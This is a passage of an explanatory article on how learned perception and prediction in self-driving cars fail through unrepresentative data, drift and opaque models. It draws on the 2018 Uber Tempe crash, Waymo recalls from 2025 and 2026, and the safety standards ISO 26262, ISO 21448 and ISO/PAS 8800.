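# Machine-learning failures in self-driving perception and prediction: unrepresentative data, drift and opaque models

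## How a learned driving system sees, predicts and can go wrong

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does the whole driving task without human supervision. Robotaxis are its best-known use. Waymo, an American company that began as Google's self-driving car project in 2009, reports more than 200 million driverless miles in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Such systems depend on machine learning because nobody can write rules that describe how a pedestrian looks in every light, coat and posture. Engineers instead collect recorded examples, have people mark the right answers, and adjust a model, usually a deep neural network, until its outputs match those answers.

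Perception turns camera, lidar and radar signals into a list of objects, each with a class, position and speed. Trajectory prediction then estimates the paths that other road users may take over the next few seconds and the probability of each. A wrong output from either can put the car on a collision course even when the hardware works as intended.

### From the sensors to the brakes

The traditional design is a chain of modules, each working on the output of the one before. For example, suppose a car is travelling at 50 km/h down a city street lined with parked vans when a woman steps out between two of them, 20 metres ahead.

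The system starts with data from its sensors. Cameras supply colour and texture, lidar (a laser scanner) supplies a cloud of points with their distances, and radar supplies range and speed, even in bad weather. Some developers use fewer types of sensor, and Tesla's robotaxis have only cameras. The sensors output a grid of pixel values, thousands of lidar points and a few radar echoes. If a van hides half of the woman, the data cover only the other half.

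The detector receives these numbers and outputs a list of boxes, each with a class label such as "pedestrian" or "car" and a confidence score. Someone has to define these labels beforehand. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) give the example of a pedestrian defined as a person within the road who is neither riding nor sitting in a vehicle, and they list posture, extent, motion and activity among the attributes that matter for driving. The woman's true state might be "standing still", but the software can only estimate it, or at best give a probability for each state she might be in.

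But a detector typically outputs only the box and the label and leaves out the surrounding scene, according to *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026), a student review of the two main designs. If the woman is looking at her phone, the detector probably won't pass that on.

The tracker then works out which boxes in successive video frames belong to the same object, and derives the object's speed and heading from its change in position. The tracker needs steady detections for this and does not always get them. *Deep Learning Safety Concerns in Automated Driving Perception* (Abrecht, Hirsch and colleagues, 2024), a catalogue of such problems by engineers at the car-parts supplier Bosch, describes detectors that pick up an object only sporadically over a short video, or with wildly varying confidence, although the picture hardly changes. If the detector finds the woman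 only in frames one, two and five, the tracker may drop her and start again, with no usable speed estimate in the meantime.

The trajectory predictor takes the tracked objects, usually with a map, and outputs several possible paths for each object. It might give a 70% chance that the woman keeps walking across the lane and a 30% chance that she stops and steps back. The planner uses the objects and their predicted paths to choose the car's own path and speed, and a controller turns that choice into steering, throttle and braking.

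An early mistake can affect every later step in this chain. If the detector labels the woman a cyclist, the predictor will favour the paths cyclists usually take, along the lane rather than across it. The planner will then choose a response that suits a cyclist riding along the lane, even if the woman is crossing it.

A driving system can also reach the correct answer too late. At 50 km/h, the car covers 13.9 metres every second. If it brakes hard, at 7 m/s², its braking distance is v²/2a = 13.9² / (2 × 7), or about 13.8 metres. Recognising the woman one second late therefore uses up about as much road as braking does. If she is 20 metres away, a car that brakes at once stops about 6 metres short of her (ignoring delays in the computer and the brakes). A car that brakes one second later has about 6 metres left and hits her at roughly 37 km/h. Even a tenth of a second's delay adds 1.4 metres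 to the stopping distance. Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov was discussing this kind of case, an object appearing from behind a parked car, when he said that "milliseconds really matter" in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*.

### One network instead of a chain

In the modular design, engineers tune each part against its own target, such as hand-drawn boxes for the detector and recorded paths for the predictor. An end-to-end model is a single network trained to turn sensor data into a driving path. Nebot and Berrio Perez (2026) explain in *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* that the training procedure measures the error at the driving output and sends corrections back through every layer to the raw input. The network can then keep whatever information helps with driving, including details that a box and a label would have left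 out.

People use the term "end-to-end" loosely. In its narrowest sense, it means a network that turns camera images straight into steering commands. *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Guan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also counts systems that output objects and predicted paths along the way, provided that all the parts are trained together with the final plan as the goal. If such a system fails to brake for a pedestrian, an engineer can check whether the pedestrian was ever in the object list. Without readable intermediate outputs, the log shows only what the sensors recorded and that the car did not brake.

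Waymo's system falls in between, according to the company's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025). One component fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and "embeddings", long lists of numbers with no human-readable meaning. A second uses a model that can handle rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle, to interpret camera images. A decoder uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and to generate paths for the car, which a separate onboard validation layer checks. Training corrections flow through the whole model, as in an end-to-end design, but the system still produces a list of objects. By contrast, Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) describes Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as developing networks that turn raw sensor data directly into steering commands.

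### Training on one distribution, driving in another

Both designs learn in the same basic way, and the way they learn explains most of what can go wrong. Write x for an input, such as a camera image, and y for the right answer, such as the boxes and labels that a careful person would draw on it. The engineers have n such pairs. These come from some distribution P, meaning the particular mix of streets, weather, people and cameras that the recording effort happened to produce. Training adjusts the model f to make the average error on these pairs as small as possible:

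(1/n) × Σ loss( f(xᵢ), yᵢ )

Loss is a number that grows as the model's output gets further from the right answer. Statisticians call the procedure of minimising average loss over the training data "empirical risk minimisation".

The car, however, drives in a distribution Q, the mix of inputs and right answers that it meets on the road. Safety depends on the error under Q, which engineers can't calculate during development because they have only their samples. They usually hold back part of the data as a test set, but if that set also comes from P, a good score on it is evidence about the error under P. In *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles*, Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues (2020) therefore call the error rate in open-world use the operational error, and warn that it can be higher than the error rate on the test set. Any difference between P and Q is called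 distribution shift.

Averaging errors over all examples can hide dangerous failures even when driving conditions match the training data. Abrecht and colleagues point out that standard loss functions give every example equal weight, whereas safety engineers think of risk as frequency multiplied by severity. Suppose that one in a thousand pedestrians in the data uses a wheelchair, and that the detector misses every one of them. These failures add only a tenth of a percentage point to its miss rate for pedestrians (the share it fails to detect), so they are easy to overlook. The usual classification loss also takes no account of how dangerous a mistake is, although mistaking a person for road is far more dangerous than mistaking a bus for a truck. Engineers can give the dangerous cases more weight or show them to the model more often, but first they have to know which cases those are.

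In the simplest case, P and Q differ from the start. Data representativeness is how closely the training and test data match the situations the car will meet, including rare and dangerous ones. It is judged against the operational design domain (ODD), which is the set of roads, weather, speeds and times of day for which the developer designed the system. A car designed for motorways, for example, needs no data from mountain tracks. Within the ODD, though, the variety of situations has no practical limit. A developer can specify "urban junction, rain, night" but not every coat, reflection and half-hidden limb the car might encounter there. The data will therefore always have gaps, and these will tend to involve rare events.

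Mismatches also arise from how engineers gather the data. They may record with one camera and fit the production car with another, or fill gaps in the data with computer-generated images that differ subtly from real ones. Czarnecki and Salay add that a sensor on a car in use may be misaligned, or calibrated differently from those that recorded the training data.

A car's own driving can also take it into situations that differ from its training data. Recordings of competent human drivers rarely show a car half out of its lane. A network trained to imitate those recordings may make a small steering error that puts the car in this unfamiliar position, and its next output is then likely to be worse. Guan and colleagues describe how these errors compound until the car leaves its route or hits something.

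### When the road changes after release

P can also match Q quite well at release and stop matching later. Drift is distribution shift that develops after release, and its two forms call for different remedies. Any distribution over inputs and answers factors into P(x), how often each input occurs, and P(y|x), which answer is right for a given input.

Electric scooters are an example of a change in P(x). They brought a new kind of input to cities, but the old inputs kept their meaning, since a person on foot was still a pedestrian. The survey *Understanding Continual Learning Settings with Data Distribution Drift Analysis* (2021) classifies the arrival of an unknown class as this kind of change. Abrecht and colleagues note that nobody foresaw electric scooters, that many detection datasets do not contain them, and that a detector would generally label their riders as pedestrians. The confidence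 score will not reliably reveal the error, because most detectors use scores that divide confidence among a fixed set of classes. A scooter rider therefore has to be assigned to one of those classes, possibly with a high score.

P(y|x) would change if, for example, a city gave pedestrians priority at every unmarked junction. A man at the kerb who usually waited for an approaching car before the rule would now usually walk. The trajectory predictor would receive the same scene as before, but the correct prediction would be different, which is concept drift in the strict sense.

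*One or Two Things We know about Concept Drift* (2023) gives "real drift" as the usual name for a change in the right answer and "virtual drift" or "data drift" for a change in the inputs, while *Learning under Concept Drift* (2020) applies "concept drift" to either. Keeping "concept drift" for a change in the right answer is useful because the two kinds of change affect the old training data differently. When scooters arrive, the old data are incomplete, and the developer can add pictures of scooters. When the priority rule changes, thousands of recordings of waiting pedestrians become wrong examples, and new recordings have to outweigh or replace them. One event can also cause both kinds of change. After scooters arrive, a head and shoulders moving behind a row of parked cars, which used to mean somebody on foot, may well mean a scooter.

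Sources similarly disagree about whether seasonal changes count as drift. *Learning from Data Streams* (2022) excludes foreseeable cycles, whereas Abrecht and colleagues include summer and winter alongside ageing sensors, new fashions and new technology. For a car, the narrower definition seems to place the fault correctly. A developer who releases a system in July knows that December is coming, so a failure in the first snow comes from a gap in the training data.

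A driving model's error rate can rise without any change in the car, because the inputs or the correct answers can change. Czarnecki and Salay assume that the model does not learn while it drives, so it gives the same output for the same input until the developer releases an update. Waymo describes a cycle in which it collects examples of poor driving from its fleet, trains on improved versions of them, tests the result in simulation and deploys it once its safety checks are complete. An update can also cause update regression, in which the new version does worse on situations that the old one handled. For example, adding data for a neglected group of road users can alter performance on the others.

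### What the model relies on

Whether a difference between P and Q does harm depends on which features the model uses. If a pedestrian detector relied mainly on leg movement, long winter coats that hide the legs would be a serious problem, but a new style of hat would not. An engineer could identify the features used by conventional code by reading it, but nobody can do this with a learned model. This inability of engineers or assessors to say why a model gave a particular output is called incomprehensibility.

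Abrecht and colleagues trace this opacity to two causes. Training, rather than an engineer, determines which features the network extracts from the pixels, and most of those features mean little to a human. The network then turns them into an output through too many simple non-linear units for anyone to follow. Engineers also can't check the model against a specification because, as Mohseni and colleagues observe, it learned its classes from data, without formal definitions. The model may therefore learn something its designers did not intend. In one experiment that the Bosch engineers cite, adding a guitar to a picture of a monkey made the network detect a person, presumably because guitars usually appeared with people in its training pictures. A pedestrian detector might similarly rely on zebra crossings and score well until someone crosses elsewhere. Two models can also reach the same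 test score but fail in different situations.

This makes it difficult to decide whether to approve the car. A developer argues for approval with a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles*, a briefing by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to be on the market. The assessor is the authority, technical service or independent reviewer that judges this argument. Engineers ordinarily support it by identifying the sources of error and showing how the design deals with each. They largely cannot do this for a learned model, and Abrecht and colleagues conclude that evaluation consists mostly of statistical tests of a black box. Such tests measure errors on a sample, so the assessor still has to ask how closely the sample resembles Q.

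## Failures recorded on the road and their stated causes

In the United States, two federal agencies publish records of such failures. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates crashes and determines their probable cause, without assigning blame. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) regulates vehicle safety and oversees recalls. A manufacturer that recalls a vehicle sends NHTSA a "Part 573" report, which has separate fields for the defect, its cause and the remedy.

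Waymo left the field for the cause blank in its reports on school buses, flooded roads and freeway construction zones. Readers have to infer why the software failed from Waymo's description of the defect, the dates and the fix. The 2018 Uber crash is better documented because NTSB investigators could use the car's logs.

### Uber in Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a 49-year-old woman in Tempe, Arizona. She was pushing a bicycle across a dry, lit road outside a crosswalk. The car, a Volvo XC90, was travelling at about 45 mph (72 km/h) under the control of Uber's experimental driving system. An operator sat behind the wheel to take over in an emergency.

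The timeline below comes from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). It shows how the system classified the woman at each moment and the path it predicted for her.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
| 5.2 | Other (from lidar) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
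| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between stationary and along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, directly in its path |

The sensors detected her early enough for the car to stop. At 5.6 seconds before impact, the car was about 110 metres away, and braking at 7 m/s² would have stopped it in about 28 metres. Nearly all of that margin was lost while the system made wrong predictions.

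The predictor used an object's class and its tracking history, meaning the places where the system had already detected it. The class determined a likely goal. For example, an object labelled "vehicle" in a traffic lane got the goal of following that lane. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded the tracking history, so after each change the predictor had only the latest position of the woman crossing the road and no evidence that she was moving. The label "other" had no goal, so when the system labelled her "other", it treated her as stationary.

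A steady but wrong label would not have helped, because when the label stayed at "vehicle" or "bicycle" for a moment, the system predicted that she would travel along the next lane, as a car or a cyclist would. Even when someone was correctly labelled a pedestrian, Uber's design assigned no goal of crossing unless the person was near a crosswalk. The system could still have predicted her crossing from her measured speed, but only if it had kept detecting her and labelling her a pedestrian, which it never did.

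The operator in the crash and her colleagues told investigators that they routinely encountered people crossing outside crosswalks during tests, and Uber trained its operators to watch for them. Yet the design of Uber's predictor did not properly account for such crossings.

The system detected that the woman was in its path 1.2 seconds before impact, but its emergency rules then delayed the braking. Uber had limited automatic braking to 7 m/s² and had limited how quickly it could build up. If avoiding a collision required exceeding either limit, the software withheld braking for one second while it checked the hazard and the operator had a chance to react. Uber told the NTSB that it wanted to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. After that second, the car still couldn't avoid the woman within those limits, so the system sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had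 not designed it to brake hard just to make an impact less severe.

The operator had been looking down towards where she kept her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph (63 km/h). By a rough calculation from the logged speeds, braking at 7 m/s² from 1.2 seconds before impact, with the braking building up at the faster rate Uber later allowed, would have cut the impact speed to about 23 mph (37 km/h).

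The NTSB gave the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of safeguards against their complacency as contributing factors, along with the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. It mentioned the prediction error only in its findings, as a known limitation whose risk Uber did not manage. That ranking makes sense for a test car with a human backup, but the same error would matter much more in a car with nobody at the wheel.

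Uber changed the system before it resumed testing in December 2018. The new version kept an object's tracking history when the label changed and treated crossing between junctions as a possible goal for any pedestrian. It also braked hard without the one-second delay, even if braking would only reduce the force of a collision. Volvo's own emergency braking, which Uber had previously switched off during automated driving, stayed on.

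Uber then simulated the crash with software from September 2018. In the simulation, the system labelled the woman a pedestrian at 88 metres, predicted her path correctly and braked in time. Uber ran this test itself on a crash it had already studied in detail, so the result shows that the changes work in this case but is weak evidence that they would work in others. The NTSB does not list new training data among the technical changes.

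### Waymo and stopped school buses

Waymo's robotaxis have no operator on board, and much of the public record of their failures consists of recalls. The early recalls followed incidents in which the cars bumped into gates or chains at low speed, hit telephone poles or responded wrongly to vehicles under tow, according to AutoConnectedCar's *Waymo Calls Robotaxis Off Freeways Due to Construction Zone Entries* (2026). The cars don't need to go to a garage for these recalls, because Waymo owns them and can update the software itself. Waymo may file the recall report months after it releases the new software. Its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), filed in May 2025, covers software versions that preceded a November 2024 release.

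In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles over faulty software. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) describes cars that stopped or slowed for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, then drove on while the lights were still flashing or the arm was still out. All 50 states require drivers to stop for such a bus, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*.

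The driving system has a function that keeps the car from blocking "priority vehicles", which include public buses and school buses. While the car was yielding to a school bus, the software sometimes determined that the car might be blocking that bus or another priority vehicle. The car then moved off to clear the way.

This function had existed for some time, but the fault appeared only with the release of 20 August 2025, in which Waymo changed how it predicts what other road users intend to do. The new method presumably predicted more often that the stopped bus was about to move, although Waymo doesn't describe the individual predictions. This is an update regression. The new predictor may well have been more accurate on average, but an older rule that used its output no longer worked properly.

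Waymo gives the following dates:

- Mid-September 2025: the release reaches most of the fleet.
- 22 September: a car slows to 5 mph for a school bus and then drives on, the first known event.
- October: engineers investigate a rise in such events and find the fault.
- 30 October: an internal safety committee decides to send out a fix ahead of the normal schedule.
- 5 to 17 November: all affected cars receive the fix.
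- 2 December: Waymo's Safety Board decides on a recall.

Eight weeks passed between the first known event and the last repair. Waymo counted 12 traffic citations linked to the fault and no collisions. CBS News reported that by 5 December the Austin school district knew of 20 illegal passes during the school year and the Atlanta district knew of six. Waymo's figure includes only citations it attributes to this fault, so some of the difference may come from passes that had other causes or did not lead to a citation.

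The fix made staying stopped for a school bus a higher priority than keeping out of another vehicle's way. Waymo mentions other improvements around school buses but doesn't mention returning to the earlier prediction method, so the fix may have removed the harmful response without changing the predictions.

Austin recorded its twentieth school bus violation after Waymo said it had repaired the cars. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query, an investigation into whether a remedy worked, because "a majority of incidents" had happened after the remedy date, as quoted in Engadget's *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*. The query covers 2,895 vehicles. NHTSA also wants to know what caused the later incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant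 improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

That majority is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the period after the fix lasted almost a year. If there were ten incidents in the first two months and fifteen in the next twelve, most would fall after the fix even though the monthly rate had dropped from 5 to 1.25. The later incidents do show that the cars could still pass a stopped bus. If Waymo is right that the citations stopped in March, the most likely explanation is that the first fix covered only part of the problem and later updates dealt with more of it.

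### Waymo and flooded roads

On 20 April 2026 an empty Waymo car came to a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph speed limit. According to Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), the car detected water that it might not be able to cross, slowed down and drove on. Waymo says the defect is that its cars might slow for such water on faster roads but not stop. The recall covers 3,791 vehicles.

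Perception worked at least partly, since the system detected the water, but the planner only slowed the vehicle, which was too weak a response. Waymo calls the water "potentially untraversable" but doesn't report the software's depth estimate or its confidence in that estimate. If the estimate was much too low, slowing down may have been reasonable. The planner was probably at fault, but the available information doesn't establish this.

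The flood recall covers the fifth and sixth generations of the system from March 2022 until 20 April 2026, whereas the school-bus recall covers software from an eleven-week window. As far as the filing shows, the fault behind the flood recall did not come from a recent update.

Waymo's first remedy narrowed the operational design domain by using weather controls and map changes to keep its cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. It did not change how the cars react to water. Such restrictions can work quickly, and Waymo applied them on the day of the incident, but they depend on forecasting where the water will be. NHTSA noted in its recall letter that Waymo had not yet supplied a final remedy and asked for an amended report. In May, after the interim measure, Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News'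 *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents*.

### Waymo and freeway construction zones

Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) covers 3,871 vehicles that can drive on freeways without a human driver and lists 13 events in two groups. The first six took place in Phoenix, one on 11 April 2026 and five on 19 April. The cars did not recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it introduced measures to improve how the cars detected and responded to closures.

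On 18 May, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered freeway lanes with active construction by driving between the cones that closed them off. Waymo restricted freeway driving again. A passenger who rode through a construction zone that month told CBS News that the car had sped up despite the signs and lights. Waymo also referred to cars driving "at speed" in these zones when it described the defect.

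Waymo says that in the Bay Area events its software may have given too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway and/or failed to recognise the construction zone. The first would be a planning fault. For example, a car might detect the cones correctly but steer between them to avoid a lorry drifting out of its lane, because its planner ranked the two dangers wrongly. Training on more pictures of cones would not fix that. The second would be a fault in perception or in the map, since the planner cannot weigh a construction zone that the system never registered.

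The remedy addressed both possibilities. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them more weight relative to other hazards and slowed the car when it might be in one. Waymo also improved its advance information about planned works and gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that had entered a zone. It began to resume freeway driving on 25 June. Making these changes together was sensible for safety, but a drop in incidents would not show which change had worked, so the fix is weak evidence of the cause.

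Five cars made the same mistake in one city on one day, and seven did so a month later. Human drivers who miss a sign usually do so independently of one another, but robotaxis in a fleet run the same or closely related software, so if one car misreads a closure, the next car to arrive probably will too.

### California's freeway ban and two more recalls

On 11 November 2026 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred Waymo from operating or testing driverless cars on the state's freeways, calling the cars "an imminent hazard to public safety", CBS News reported. The agency cited three Waymo cars that had recently entered an active construction closure on US Route 101 near Burlingame, and another that had recently tried to pass police vehicles deliberately holding back traffic on Interstate 280.

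The DMV said these events came after the corrective actions that followed the May incidents. The ban will stay until Waymo shows that its fixes work, and the agency wants evidence that the cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Waymo also suspended freeway service in other states, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026). The company said it would keep testing on freeways with specialists behind the wheel.

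Waymo filed two further recalls on 19 November. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that they cover all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles. The first concerns closed freeway lanes. Citing the filing, AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* lists eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November, with no collisions. Waymo attributes the incidents to "unusual circumstances" and is still working on a remedy, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. For now, the cars stay off freeways.

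These eleven incidents show that the June remedy did not stop cars from entering closed lanes. The reason matters to the debate about training data, but it is not clear from the incidents. The cars may have misread the same sort of cones and signs as in May, which would mean the retraining or reprogramming was inadequate. Or they may have misread new layouts, which would suggest that Waymo corrected the examples it had without covering the wider class of closures.

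The second recall concerns police officers who direct traffic by hand. AutoSpies describes a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where officers were doing this. An officer signalled the robotaxi to stop, and it did. Crossing traffic then briefly hid the officer from the car's sensors. The junction looked clear, so the car moved forward and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction. This is probably the Austin crash in Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report*, a copy of a report to the regulator. In that account, the Waymo was moving at 8 mph and nobody reported an injury.

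The car had apparently detected the officer's signal and obeyed it, so a detection failure doesn't explain the error. The system probably dropped the instruction once the officer was out of sight. Uber's software had made a loosely similar error eight years earlier, when it discarded its earlier measurements of the woman because her label had changed. In both cases, the car acted without information it had held moments before. For Waymo, this is an inference from the sequence of events, and there are other possible explanations. For example, the software might have retained the order to stop but treated the empty junction as permission to go.

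Waymo began updating its cars for hand signals in mid-September, four months after the crash, and finished on 6 November.

### Sorting the causes

The table sorts the cases by the most likely type of failure. It also includes a January 2026 crash in which a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica. The child reported minor injuries. NTSB is still investigating and has not yet determined a probable cause.

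| Case | Most likely type | How firm the basis is |
|---|---|---|
| Uber, Tempe | Faulty prediction after unstable labels, worsened by the braking rules | Firm: NTSB traced each step in the logs |
| Waymo, school buses | Update regression: a change in prediction set off a bad planning decision | Mostly firm for the original fault; the causes of the later incidents are not public |
| Waymo, flooded roads | Planning decision | Fairly firm: the car detected the water, but its estimate of the danger is not public |
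| Waymo, ramp closures in Phoenix | Failure to recognise signs, possibly from unrepresentative data | Waymo states the failure to recognise; the link to data is inference |
| Waymo, construction lanes in the Bay Area | Recognition, planning or both | Waymo leaves the choice open |
| Waymo, closed lanes in autumn 2026 | Cause not public | No basis for sorting |
| Waymo, police hand signals | Planning decision, probably after the system dropped an earlier signal | Inference from the order of events |
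| Waymo, Santa Monica | Cause not public | Investigation still open |

Nobody has publicly established unrepresentative data as the cause of any of these failures. Waymo doesn't mention training data in its reports on school buses, floods and construction zones. Unrepresentative data is most plausible as a cause in Phoenix, because the cars repeatedly missed signs that a human driver would be expected to understand. But Waymo's fix included better advance information about planned works, so an outdated map may also have contributed. The cars could also have detected the signs, with the planner giving them too little weight.

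Drift in the outside world is even harder to find. Construction zones appear and disappear every week, but they are foreseeable, so a failure there points to a gap that already existed at release. Waymo itself changed the mix of situations its cars encountered when it launched freeway service in 2025. The only clear change over time in the table is Waymo's own August update, which preceded the school-bus incidents.

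Most of the Waymo cases with a known or likely cause involve planning decisions, but this doesn't show that learned perception is the smaller problem. Some faults are much easier to describe in a recall report than others. Engineers can state that the software ranked one hazard above another, and they can reverse the order. They would need an experiment to show that a network missed a ramp sign because its training pictures contained few like it. For instance, they could add such pictures, change nothing else and check whether the errors stopped. A recall also depends on somebody noticing a pattern, such as twelve citations near school buses. A detector that misses one pedestrian in an odd posture may leave only a single near miss in the logs.

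## The case for checking the training data and the model

Many safety engineers want evidence about a learned driving system's training data, training process and model before it is approved, as well as good driving on test roads. They argue that good test driving is not enough because a car can drive a very long way before a rare error in its software appears.

Suppose a detector misses every wheelchair user. Assume, for illustration, that once every million miles, on average, the car meets a wheelchair user in a place where a miss leads to a collision. If these encounters happen at random, the chance of having none in n million miles is e⁻ⁿ. A developer therefore has a 37% chance of never seeing the failure in one million miles of testing, and a 5% chance in three million. After release, a fleet that covers 200 million miles, roughly what Waymo has driven so far, would have about 200 such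 encounters. But an engineer who searches the training labels for wheelchair users can learn within minutes that there are hardly any, and a few dozen test pictures would expose the fault.

The Uber crash supports this argument. Uber's predictor did not assign the goal of crossing the street to pedestrians away from a crosswalk, although Uber's own operators routinely saw people cross in such places. A reviewer comparing those two facts could have found the flaw before the fatal crash. Uber's engineers had put that flaw in the design, where a person could read it. But in a fully learned predictor, the equivalent flaw might be a shortage of crossings away from a crosswalk in the training data, and a reviewer would have to check the data to find it.

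The Waymo school-bus fault supports this view less well, because it arose from the interaction between a new prediction method and an older rule about blocking other vehicles. A check of the new predictor alone might well have found an improvement, so developers need to test the complete system as well as check the data and the model.

### Why ISO 26262 fits learned models badly

Carmakers have long relied on ISO 26262, an international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. It covers malfunctions, such as a sensor that fails or code that doesn't do what its specification requires. Engineers start from a hazard and rate it from A to D, based on how badly people could get hurt, how often the situation comes up and how easily the driver could keep control. A hazard rated D requires the most rigorous work. The engineers then break the safety goal down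 into requirements for the system, each software component and small units of code, and they test each level against its own requirements. An assessor can trace a piece of code back to the requirement it serves.

*An Analysis of ISO 26262* (Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki, 2017) compares this process with the way engineers build learned components. It identifies problems in how the standard treats hazards, faults, training sets, the share of the system left to machine learning, and software techniques.

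The deepest problem is that the training set largely takes the place of a specification. Engineers can write down when a brake controller must act and then check its code against that text. A pedestrian detector is defined mostly by a collection of examples, which can never be complete. If it misses a man carrying a mattress, nobody can point to a requirement that its code violates. End-to-end models make this worse, because ISO 26262 requires engineers to divide a system into components with their own requirements, and a single network has few places to divide.

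Many of the standard's software techniques also suit only hand-written code. Coverage, for example, measures how much of the code the tests have run. A conventional program contains many branches ("if the pedal is pressed and the speed is above 10 km/h..."), and a branch that no test has reached may contain a mistake. A neural network's code is mostly loops that multiply and add numbers. A single picture of an empty street runs nearly all of it, so the team can report close to 100% coverage even if the tests never showed the detector a pedestrian. The model stores what it learned in millions of numerical weights, and code coverage gives no information about them.

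Salay and his co-authors recommended that carmakers write partial specifications where possible, not that they avoid machine learning. They also recommended choosing techniques by their purpose instead of insisting on the ones designed for conventional code. For example, engineers review code to find mistakes before testing begins, and a review of the training data could serve part of that purpose for a learned detector.

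### Failures without a broken part

A detector that misses wheelchair users because its training data included none is working as its engineers built it. The failure therefore falls largely outside ISO 26262, which covers hazards caused by malfunctions.

ISO 21448, on the "safety of the intended functionality", fills this gap. It covers hazards that arise from foreseeable misuse or because a working system isn't good enough for the situation. It applies where safety depends on sensors and algorithms that track the surroundings, according to ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), a later specification that builds on both standards.

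Under ISO 21448, engineers look for "triggering conditions", circumstances that turn a weakness into dangerous behaviour. For instance, a camera-based detector may be poor at detecting people with bright light behind them. A low sun at the end of the street is then the triggering condition, and the dangerous behaviour is the car's failure to brake.

Engineers sort the scenarios a car might meet by whether they are known and whether they are dangerous. They handle known dangerous scenarios by improving the system or restricting where it drives. They use road tests, simulation and analysis to look for unknown ones, which they can handle the same way once found. It is hard to decide when to stop searching, because a month without discoveries may mean either that few unknown dangerous scenarios remain or that the team looked in the wrong places.

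ISO 21448 gives engineers a reason to care about a detector's weaknesses, but they still need a way to trace a weakness to the data or the training.

### Bosch's list of safety concerns

Engineers at Bosch tried to supply part of that method by listing what can go wrong inside a learned perception model. *Safety Concerns and Mitigation Approaches Regarding the Use of Deep Learning in Safety-Critical Perception Tasks* (Willers, Sudholt and colleagues, 2020) describes nine "safety concerns" and ways to reduce each. Three of the concerns match the hazards of unrepresentative data, drift and opaque models.

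| Hazard | Bosch's concern | Main mitigation | What the mitigation leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepresentative data | The data distribution is a poor approximation of the real world | A justified plan for collecting data | The plan covers only the situations its writers thought of |
| Drift | The distribution shifts over time | Continued learning and updates | An update can break something that worked |
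| Incomprehensibility | The model's behaviour is incomprehensible | Methods that help people interpret the model, such as maps of the pixels that influenced an output | A map shows where the model found its evidence, which may not explain the decision |

The other six concerns are unknown behaviour in rare critical situations, unreliable confidence scores, brittleness (a tiny change in the picture changes the output), poor separation of training and test data, dependence on label quality, and metrics that give too little weight to safety. Several of these can make the three main hazards harder to notice. For example, if pictures of the same street taken on the same afternoon are in both the training and test sets, the detector will score well on a street it has practically memorised, and the score will hide the gap in the data.

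In a later catalogue, Abrecht and colleagues revised this list after feedback from experts in driving and safety, and grouped the concerns into categories so that people from different departments can work on them together. This helps because the person who buys the cameras, the person who writes the labelling instructions and the person who trains the network can all contribute to the same gap. Abrecht and colleagues also report that the list influenced the specification that became ISO/PAS 8800.

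A list like this helps a team remember known problems, but it can't show that the team has solved them, and ticking off all nine would prove very little about a particular car.

### The lifecycle in ISO/PAS 8800

ISO/PAS 8800 is ISO's specification on AI in road vehicles. PAS stands for "publicly available specification", which ISO can publish faster than a full international standard. It came out in December 2024, and ISO already lists it as due for revision. It covers safety-related systems that use AI, chiefly machine learning, in series-production road vehicles other than mopeds, so it applies to a learned engine controller as well as to a robotaxi. It doesn't go into the details of any particular method, including deep neural networks, which driving systems mostly use.

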